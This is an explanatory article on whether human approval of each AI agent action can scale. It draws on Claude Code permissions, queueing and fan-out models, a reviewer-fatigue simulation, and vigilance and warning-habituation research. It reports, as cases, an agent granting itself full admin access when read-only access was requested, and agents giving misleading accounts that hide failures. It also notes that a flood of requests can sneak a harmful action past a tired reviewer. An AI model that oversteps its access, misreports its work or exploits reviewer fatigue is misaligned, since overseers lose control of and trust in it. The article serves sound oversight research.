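# Whether Human Approval of AI Agents' Actions Can Scale, and What Can Replace It

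## What per-action approval is and what it would mean for it to scale

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions. Each action is one step taken with a software tool, such as running a command, editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Some actions are hard or impossible to undo, so a common safeguard is to have the agent pause before an action until a person allows or denies it. This is called per-action approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, notes that most systems in production include points where a person can inspect, approve or reject what the agent proposes. The safeguard is easy to understand when one person watches one agent take a few steps. But agents now also run for hours and in groups, and researchers and developers disagree about whether per-action approval can work at that scale.

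### One coding task, action by action

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because its documentation covers the process in detail. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs something from the user. It cannot touch a file directly, so it produces a request to use a tool, and the program around it, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. The approval prompt appears after the model makes the request and before the harness carries it out. According to Anthropic, the harness, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so telling the model to be careful changes what it tries to do but not what it can do.

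Suppose a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts, one file of a larger program. In the trace that Anthropic gives for this task, the agent does the following:

1. It runs `npm test`, the command that starts the project's tests, and gets three failures.
2. It reads auth.ts.
3. It reads auth.test.ts, the file that holds the tests.
4. It edits auth.ts.
5. It runs `npm test` again, and all three tests pass.

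Claude Code offers per-action approval in Manual mode, which Anthropic describes as pausing before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In the five-action task, the two reads would run without approval, but the edit and both test runs would each require it, for a total of three prompts. Larger tasks can involve dozens of actions.

The prompt for the test run shows the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that executes typed commands), a short description of the purpose, and the command itself. The user has up to four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again about `npm test` commands; yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place; or no. Most prompts also accept a comment. If the user refuses with a comment, the model receives it as the reason and the agent continues, usually with a different approach. Refusing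 without a comment normally ends the agent's turn. A comment on a yes reaches the model only after the action has run, so it can affect only later steps.

Answering "don't ask again" creates a standing rule, a permission set in advance that covers all later actions of the same kind. For shell commands, Claude Code keeps that rule for future sessions in the same code repository. A user who is tired of the prompts can therefore turn many of them off from the prompt itself. Most users also no longer start in manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, and newer versions of Claude Code extend this to interactive sessions on every plan.

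### Approving, watching and reviewing

Approving individual actions is one role a person can have in overseeing an AI agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several others, from setting the goal to investigating an incident, and notes that the roles differ in the information available, the delay and the workload.

When approving a plan, a person reads what the agent intends to do before it changes anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the files and writes a proposal, which the user can approve, edit or send back. One decision can then cover dozens of actions. But the user has only approved what the agent intended to do, and an agent that adjusts after every result may take steps that weren't in the plan.

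When a person watches an agent with the power to interrupt it, the agent does not wait for permission. In Claude Code, pressing the escape key cancels the action in progress, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. If the person does nothing, the agent keeps going, whereas under per-action approval it would stop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers a study by Anthropic, reports that new users tend to approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

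Reviewing afterwards means inspecting work the agent has already done, for instance by reading a list of the lines it changed. This is reasonable when the user can reverse the work. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the user can restore the old version, but the snapshots don't cover actions on remote databases, live deployments or outside services, so they can't undo an email the agent has sent.

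In the usual sense, given in *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a human in the loop intervenes directly inside the decision cycle, while a human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes when needed. By these definitions, people who approve actions or plans are in the loop and people who watch are on it. "Human in the loop" also has broader meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people supply the feedback that developers use for training.

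Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) draws a stricter division, based on cause and effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. A human in the loop is "constitutive", meaning that the process produces no output without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is "corrective", meaning that the process runs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override its output. Corrective oversight can happen live, afterwards through periodic log reviews and audits, or in advance, when people decide which actions the system may take.

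Per-action approval fares badly under this scheme. The approver is a gate in the process, and on Baum and Laux's account, a gate that people pass routinely provides no oversight. That seems right for an approver who clicks yes without reading, but less so for one who studies each request and refuses some, since that person does correct the agent. Whether a person "in the loop" provides any scrutiny therefore depends on how they handle the requests.

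### The separate jobs of approval

The most familiar purpose of approval is to prevent harm. A reviewer does this well if they have a high catch rate, meaning they stop a large share of the harmful or unauthorised actions that come up.

Approval also confirms what the user wants. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that submits receipts from a business trip and finds that the expense system has flagged a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent may pause to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. Nothing here is dangerous, but some gaps in an agent's plan are questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. A related problem is overreach, where an agent goes beyond the task it was given. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full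 administrative control. That was overreach whether or not it caused damage, because the employee had not asked for that level of access.

The remaining job of approval is to assign responsibility. When a manager approves a payment, the record shows who authorised it and who must answer for it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly divides the reasons an agent should pause for a person into human authority, contextual judgment and clarification of intent.

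A design can do one of these jobs and fail at another. A reviewer who approves everything unread leaves a complete record of responsibility but prevents no harm. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, calls this ceremonial review and contrasts it with substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the reasoning. Faas and colleagues warn that reviewers can end up bearing responsibility for outcomes they had no effective way to influence. Software that blocks destructive commands may prevent a great deal of harm but can't determine which of two acceptable hotels the traveller would prefer. A user who approves a plan may have settled the question of intent and still miss a harmful step in its execution. An experiment that measures catch rates is therefore evidence about harm, but it doesn't show whether the same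 design would serve for intent or responsibility.

### Four dimensions of scaling

Per-action approval scales if it keeps doing these jobs as agents do more work, without the number of reviewers having to grow at the same rate. The work can grow in four ways: more actions per hour, more agents per person, longer tasks, and actions that are harder to judge.

Speed is the most obvious pressure on per-action approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that generate intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them, and Anthropic says that manual approval requires developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day. Because the agent has to wait for each answer, either it sits idle or the person starts answering faster than they can read. Answering that fast contributes to approval fatigue, in which reviewers scrutinize requests less as the requests repeat.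 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they are approving.

Each additional agent brings more requests to approve, so one person can serve only a limited number of agents. Adding agents also scatters the information a reviewer needs. Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel, and Anthropic acknowledges that this work is no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions. A reviewer may not be able to make sense of one subagent's request without knowing what another has just done.

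During longer tasks, there may be nobody available to approve actions. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight, and they return finished code for review by morning. Manual mode would not permit this without preparation, because when a script starts Claude Code with no user present, the program denies every action that needs approval unless a rule or another program has granted it. Longer tasks also give a reviewer more history to keep in mind. An instruction from the first hour can determine whether a deletion in the sixth hour is correct, and the agent may no longer have that instruction, because Claude Code condenses older conversation as the model's working memory fills up and can lose early details.

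Actions can become harder to judge even when their number stays the same. In the example above, both test runs have the same command text, but the second executes code that the agent has just rewritten. Uploading code with `git push` is routine if it goes to the team's private repository but may be a serious leak if it goes to a public one, so the reviewer has to know the destination as well as the command. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the reviewer must assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions. They add that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. An organisation can hire more reviewers to handle more requests, but this will not help much when none of them understands the action.

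### The claim in dispute

The disputed claim is that per-action review may suit early or rare high-stakes use but cannot be the permanent arrangement.

"Early" refers to the period before people know how an agent behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports most of this claim, stating that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, and that developers can relax approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated reliability. "Rare high-stakes use" covers actions important enough to justify an interruption. Even as Anthropic moved users to auto mode, it continued to recommend that they personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (live systems). Anthropic promotes longer unattended runs as a benefit of auto mode, so it has an interest in arguing against routine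 prompts, but this recommendation goes against that interest.

The strong claim that per-action approval cannot scale could be true for two reasons. The number of requests may outgrow the time people have to review them, in which case better prompts would only postpone the problem. Or people may stop looking even when they have time, perhaps because the prompts come too often and help too little. The claim would be wrong if well-supported reviewers could keep a high catch rate at the volumes agents produce.

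The exception for rare use may not hold either. Mitchell and colleagues cite the researcher Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that as an automated system does more, its operators lose more of the skill and awareness they need to step in. Someone who sees one request a week will not suffer from repetition, but may be poorly prepared to judge that request.

There are three main responses. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to support the reviewer better, with interfaces that restore awareness of what the agent is doing, deliberate points of friction, training, and staff rotation. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe using fixed rules to block dangerous actions and pass low-risk ones, so that a person reviews only the rest. Anthropic's auto mode hands routine review to a second model, which checks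 actions before they run and blocks those it classes as risky.

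## How many actions one person can review

Much of the case against per-action approval is that agents take too many actions for a person to review. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the online identity standards body the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) calls it impossible to require human approval for every autonomous action, because one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to get more clicks. Within seconds, the agent could make hundreds of calls to the advertising system to pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds. An analyst who had to approve each call would soon start approving by reflex. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a deployment.

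Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued instead that reviewers' attention declines, in a June 2026 interview with The Register. According to The Next Web's report on the interview, he said that people who repeatedly have to approve or reject agents' actions will do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compared them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but eventually miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms. If he is right, approval would fail even when reviewers have plenty of time. However, the nurse comparison is an analogy, and Brandwine gave no figures for how quickly reviewers get worse.

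Other large companies hold similar views. The Next Web quotes Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, describing a move to AI-led cyber defence that humans oversee, and reports IBM's warning that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering." Amazon and Google have a commercial interest in this position because both sell agents, which are more attractive to customers when they interrupt less. Amazon does try to keep someone responsible for what an agent does, which is one purpose of approval. Its logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee, and whoever deployed the agent answers for an outage even if nobody approved the step that caused it.

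### Requests against reviewing time

Suppose a reviewer takes 30 seconds over each request, although real decision times depend on the task and the prompt. One person can review at most 120 requests an hour, but twenty agents that each ask 30 times an hour produce 600. After the first hour, 480 requests are still waiting, and clearing them would take four more hours even if no new ones arrived. To keep up, the reviewer would have to decide every six seconds. South's "thousands" of daily decisions would also be too many for one person in an eight-hour day, because even 1,000 decisions at 30 seconds each take more than eight hours.

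Few people run twenty agents, but at the assumed rate three would take up three-quarters of a reviewer's time and four would take up all of it. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures are only a rough guide to the reviewing load, because they count agents running at the same time, many of which may rarely need approval.

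A reviewer can't actually work at full capacity, because requests bunch together. Three may arrive in one minute and none in the next two, and the reviewer can't save the idle minutes for later. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait before a single reviewer starts on a request:

average wait = load ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of requests the reviewer can clear per hour, the arrival rate is the number that come in per hour, and the load is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. With a service rate of 120 and an arrival rate of 108, the load is 90% and the average wait is 0.9 ÷ (120 − 108) = 0.075 hours, or 4.5 minutes. Six more requests an hour raise the load to 95% and halve the gap between the two rates, so the average wait grows to 9.5 minutes.

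| Load | Requests per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 0.5 minutes |
| 75% | 90 | 1.5 minutes |
| 90% | 108 | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 114 | 9.5 minutes |
| 99% | 118.8 | 49.5 minutes |

The formula holds when requests arrive randomly and independently, and when decision times vary widely around their average. If every decision took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long, but they would still rise steeply near full load.

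Per-action approval differs from the formula because an agent waiting for an answer can't send another request. The queue for twenty agents therefore never holds more than twenty requests, and excess demand leaves agents idle. If agents work for 90 seconds between requests and each decision takes 30 seconds, an agent with its own reviewer asks every two minutes. When twenty such agents share one reviewer, each gets an answer only every ten minutes, so it works for 90 seconds and then waits for eight and a half minutes.

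When approval is strictly enforced, actions wait until the reviewer has read them, so an overloaded reviewer holds up the work. The danger is that even an alert, careful reviewer may clear the backlog by reading less. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at an AI-written draft, estimates how likely it is to contain an error, and decides whether to check it properly. Each minute of checking delays everything else in the queue, so as the queue grows, the reviewer becomes more selective about what to check. The model concerns drafts, but someone with nineteen stalled agents faces much the same choice.

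Some decisions also have a deadline. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into agent systems, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time in which someone could still undo the action without the cost growing. If the wait is longer, the escalation is too slow to be useful. In one of its examples, a purchase order of €50,000 or more pauses for a procurement manager, and the system denies it if no answer comes within 600 seconds. If one manager worked alone at 95% load, with the 30-second decisions assumed above, the average wait would be 570 seconds, just under the limit. But waits vary widely, so the system would deny about 35% of the orders before anyone had looked at them (somewhat fewer in practice, because denied requests leave the queue).

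*SARC* requires this kind of refusal whenever no operator can respond in time. Allowing the action by default would be worse, since the safeguard would disappear when the reviewer is busiest. But refusing by default blocks legitimate orders along with bad ones.

### Hiring more reviewers

More reviewers would shorten the queue. At 600 requests an hour, five reviewers would have no slack, and the wait would grow without limit. *SARC* calculates the average wait for several reviewers who share one queue as the probability that a request has to wait, divided by the difference between the reviewers' combined service rate and the arrival rate. With six reviewers, 59% of requests have to wait, and the average wait over all requests is about 18 seconds.

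Hiring therefore solves the problem of delay, but it takes roughly one reviewer for every three agents. That ratio may be reasonable for a bank's payment desk, but it is hard to justify for agents meant to save labour. The number of reviewers also still has to grow almost as fast as the number of requests. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, shows that if demand grows at a compound rate while review capacity stays fixed, and the institution keeps its backlog within bounds, the share of demand it can admit falls towards zero at that same rate. If requests doubled each year and no reviewers were added, the reviewed share would halve each year.

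Reviewers in a shared pool also know less about each task. They may recognise a command that deletes a database but often can't tell whether the user wanted it deleted. This lack of context is a bigger problem for confirming intent than for preventing obvious harm.

### What fan-out measures

Robotics researchers faced a similar problem when they asked how many machines one operator could handle. They called the answer fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built the measure from two quantities. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the operator needs to get it going again. Interaction effort divided by the sum of the two gives the fraction of the operator's time that one robot demands, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

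fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

For the agents in the example, neglect time is 90 seconds and each interaction takes 30 seconds, so the fan-out is (90 + 30) ÷ 30 = 4. This matches the earlier finding that a fourth agent would fill the hour.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested a version of this equation with simulated robots searching mazes. In each competition, eight people raced for cash prizes, each with eighteen robots available. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, and people kept an average of 1.46 of them active at a time. Robots that bounced off obstacles raised the average to 2.94, and robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles raised it to 5.11. In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept 9.09 of the planning robots active. All three types used the same interface, and the interaction effort that Olsen and Wood calculated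 from the results barely changed between them, as the equation predicts.

A more capable robot can go longer without help, so one person can run more of them. Per-action approval largely removes this benefit. A coding agent may be able to work alone for an hour, but if it must ask before each command, its neglect time is only the time it takes to reach the next one. Faster agents reduce fan-out further. If a newer model takes 30 seconds between requests where its predecessor took 90, fan-out falls from four to two. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of their simplest robot, fan-out dropped from 2.54 to 0.89, meaning that people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

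Slowing the agents down would give a reviewer more time for each one. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a slower robot can be left alone for longer but is a poor choice when the aim is to reach a target quickly. Slowing might be fine if the robot's job were to study the rocks and trees on the way. Whether it suits agents depends on what the user wants from them. Twenty agents limited to six requests an hour each would send a reviewer the same 120 requests an hour as four agents at full speed, and the user would get about as much approved work.

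*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and track measures such as the age of the queue and the time spent on each approval. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system must introduce delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This is a sensible rule for anyone who keeps per-action approval, because it protects reviewers from pressure to read faster, but it also means that reviewing time will determine how much the agents can do.

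### Where fan-out is too optimistic

The basic equation assumes that the machines are alike, that they work independently, and that a machine in need of help gets it immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped the last assumption. Their corrected equation adds waiting time to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

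A machine waits either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell describe the second cause as a loss of situation awareness. If each agent in the example waits an extra 30 seconds before the reviewer turns to it, the fan-out falls from 4 to 90 ÷ 60 + 1 = 2.5.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction in a simulation where one person supervised four drones on a military mission. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from operators failing to notice a problem. The prediction fell by 36% even under management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator steps in. An operator who supervises instead of approving each action therefore still has to notice problems. They also cite several studies in which operators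 who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. If that threshold applies to approving agents' actions, a reviewer should handle no more than 84 requests an hour, or fewer than three of the example's agents.

Interaction time is likely to grow with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. Choosing and recalling take longer with more robots. Consistent with this, the calculated interaction effort for the bouncing robots in their speed test fell from 3.51 to 2.51 as the number of robots people kept active fell from about four to fewer than two. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) also concludes that the older fan-out models are too optimistic, because their variables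 don't separate the robot's capability from the operator's behaviour.

Batching requests could save some of the time reviewers spend remembering what each agent is doing. Suppose this takes 10 of the 30 seconds spent on each request. A reviewer who handles ten requests from the same agent together does it only once and finishes in 210 seconds instead of 300. That raises capacity from 120 requests an hour to about 171, but 600 requests an hour would still need at least four reviewers.

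Many requests can't wait for a batch. In the auth.ts task, the agent has to see which tests fail before it can propose an edit, so the first test run and the edit need separate decisions. Batching works best when an agent has other things to do while it waits. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search existing records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer before the person replies.

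Wang and colleagues prove that ranking agents by separately computed scores cannot always identify the best question to answer next, because the best choice depends on all the questions waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, it reduced a combined measure that includes delay, searching and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. A gain of this size is worthwhile but would not close a fivefold gap between requests and capacity. Scheduling may also help less with approvals than with clarifying questions, because Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly and that an agent can often keep working while it waits.

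All the work on fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep usefully busy. In the maze experiments, failure was visible because a robot in trouble stopped moving, but an agent that receives a mistaken approval keeps working. A reviewer could respond to four agents without delay and still catch none of their harmful actions.

### A reviewer who becomes less reliable

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) combines the arguments from volume and attention by modelling a reviewer whose catch rate falls as requests accumulate. In Turan's model, a program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model, by default Anthropic's Haiku, scores the rest. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run without review, and all others go to the reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more requests.

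Turan tested the guard on 125 coding-agent actions, labelling 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Each combination of label and decision has a cost:

| Label | Cost if the action runs without review | Cost if it goes to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Missing one action from the last row counts as much as fifty false alarms. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the policy with the lowest total penalty is to escalate almost everything. The guard was also poor at separating dangerous actions from safe ones, so to miss no dangerous ones, it had to send the reviewer nearly all the safe ones too. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio was a choice and that a less extreme ratio would give a different policy.

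The next step is to let the simulated reviewer make mistakes. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% for the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

A dangerous action can now get through in two ways. The guard may score it too low and let it run, or the guard may escalate it to a reviewer who then approves it. A higher threshold causes more of the first kind of failure and a lower threshold causes more of the second, so the best policy lies somewhere in between. Turan calculated it for three capacities:

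| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous, including those that needed approval as well as those to block. With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets about 47 of them through, while the best policy, which asks the person less often, lets through about 35.

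Even the best policy performs badly. Escalating 64% of the set means sending 80 requests to a reviewer whose performance starts to decline after 25. This is the best option only because the guard is so weak that letting more actions run unreviewed would be worse. The 64% figure also minimises the number of dangerous actions let through without weighting them by severity, so a missed action that only needed approval counts the same as one that should never have run. Someone who cared fifty times as much about the worst actions might choose a different threshold.

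Sheer volume can also be used against a reviewer by someone who wants a harmful request to pass unnoticed.

The labels are another weak point, because reviewers may disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had three reviewers label the 125 actions and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The result was 0.52, which counts as moderate. One reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and another only 45. The majority verdict matched Turan's own label 74% of the time.

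The 0.52 is weak evidence about how far real reviewers would agree, because the three reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. Turan gave them different attitudes to risk, so some of the disagreement was by design. If people did disagree this much, a catch rate would depend partly on whose labels the experimenter used, and a larger pool of reviewers would give less consistent decisions.

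The set of actions is also unusual. Turan picked it by hand to include hard cases, among them 23 disguised or adversarial commands, and two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous. In ordinary coding, a much smaller share would be harmful. Escalating everything might then look even worse, because safe requests would use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrived, but the guard would have easier decisions to make. The 64% figure is therefore not a suitable target for a real system.

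The central result, that more escalation can mean less safety, depends on the assumption that reviewers tire. If reviewers' reliability never fell, escalating everything would let the fewest dangerous actions through. Turan acknowledges this dependence and proposes a study to fit the curve to real people. The assumed curve overstates reliability because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and understates it because it leaves out recovery after a break. Research on attention gives reason to expect some decline, but Turan did not derive the capacity of 25 or the two-point drop per request from measurements of people.

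## Studies of vigilance, warnings and automation before AI agents

Turan's model assumes that reviewers get worse as requests accumulate. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists and security researchers measured how people fail at this kind of work and found several different problems. Attention can decline over a long session. People miss things that rarely appear. They stop reading a prompt they have seen many times (habituation), and they accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong (automation bias). Discussions of approval fatigue often treat these as one problem, but they need different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer, for instance, but harmful actions will still be rare and therefore easy to miss.

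### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched, despite their training and motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth designed. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white surface, one step each second. It skipped a step twelve times every 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break.

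*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. A break restored performance completely. A telephone message urging participants to try harder also improved it sharply, but telling them to be especially alert during a supposed period of danger had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, explains that observers may become less able to tell a signal from its background, start to demand stronger evidence before they report one, or stop paying attention for a while. People also often begin a session expecting more signals than there are, so part of the decline may come from learning how rare they are.

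An approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, whereas a skipped step on Mackworth's clock is over in a moment. According to the review, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal remains visible. Mackworth's result therefore applies more directly to someone watching an agent's live activity, ready to interrupt, than to someone approving each action.

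The time before performance declines also varies between experiments, so there is no universal half-hour limit. In one experiment with three displays, performance fell from the first signal onward. In others, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout.

### Harmful actions that rarely appear

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people looked for a target among other items. When the researchers reduced the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this low-prevalence effect outside the laboratory, in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

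The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The 92% is well above the 70% that Wolfe and colleagues found for targets that appeared 1% of the time, so the catch rate doesn't depend only on how often targets appear.

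If the same thing happens with agents, making them safer will make their reviewers less reliable, but will not necessarily let more harm through. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, a person reviewing 1,000 agent actions would miss 35 of 500 harmful actions at a 50% base rate, and 3 of 10 at a 1% base rate.

One explanation for the prevalence effect is that people get used to answering "no target" and do it too quickly. In an experiment described in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, giving participants a chance to correct their last answer eliminated the effect. In later experiments with harder searches, it made only a marginal difference. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead attributes much of the effect to people thinking about something else, which made their searches slower. The problems of rare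 targets and lapses of attention may therefore overlap.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms. Airports use a related method, described in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, in which software inserts images of fictional threats into X-rays of real luggage. The equivalent for AI agents would be to plant deliberate errors among the actions that people review.

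This research applies to per-action approval better than Mackworth's does, because an approver has to judge one item after another and the right answer is nearly always yes. But judging a command such as `git push` is different from recognising a gun in an X-ray, because the judgement depends on where the code is going. Reviewers of agents may therefore miss harmful actions for reasons that visual search experiments don't measure.

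### Prompts that people stop reading

Web browsers provide the largest body of evidence on how people respond to security prompts. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million warnings during ordinary browsing. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect a computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that imitate others to steal information. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity, which may mean an attack but often means only that the site is misconfigured. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

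| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded every type of warning most of the time, except Chrome's SSL warning. This is strong evidence that people do not always click through security prompts. Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher clickthrough rates for SSL warnings, but in one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue past the warning.

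The malware and phishing warnings that people heeded were also nearly always right, while SSL warnings had many false alarms. Per-action approval is more like SSL warnings, because it interrupts the user for whole categories of action and most of those actions are harmless. The low click-through rates are better evidence for prompting only when there is a specific reason to suspect danger.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of habituation. The most common SSL error in Chrome made up 56% of SSL warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings, and users clicked through those 57% of the time, about half of them within 2.7 seconds. Frequency may not fully explain the difference. The common error appears on every visit to an affected site, so users expect it, while an expired certificate may surprise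 users of a site that used to work.

Requiring an extra click to dismiss a warning did not seem to make people heed it more. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users dismissed them more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that once people decide to proceed, another click doesn't change their minds. They did not design the study to test this, and the two browsers differed in other ways.

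Android's old permission system was closer to routine approval. Before installing an app, users saw a list of what it would be able to access and could accept everything or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In both studies, about 17% looked at the permissions. Of the people observed, 42% did not know the list existed. Another 42% knew about it but didn't look, and three of those ten people volunteered that they had stopped looking. About 90% of apps showed such a list, so seeing one did little to help users judge whether an app was dangerous.

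Poor comprehension was also an obstacle. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions allowed, and reducing the number of prompts would not have fixed this. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation, so the system did help some people.

Research on medical software has tested the effect of repetition more directly. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of data from 112 primary care clinicians. The data contained almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and more than 300,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians usually saw the reminders when they opened a patient's record.

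Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. But clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits were no less likely to accept reminders. The study also did not find that acceptance declined as reminders got older. Of six new reminders, only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because patients had received the vaccine elsewhere.

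These results complicate Brandwine's comparison with emergency-room nurses by suggesting that the number of uninformative alerts matters more than how long a person has been receiving them. The evidence is mixed, though, since Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own measure of workload, the number of visits in a year, was also crude because it doesn't show how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared.

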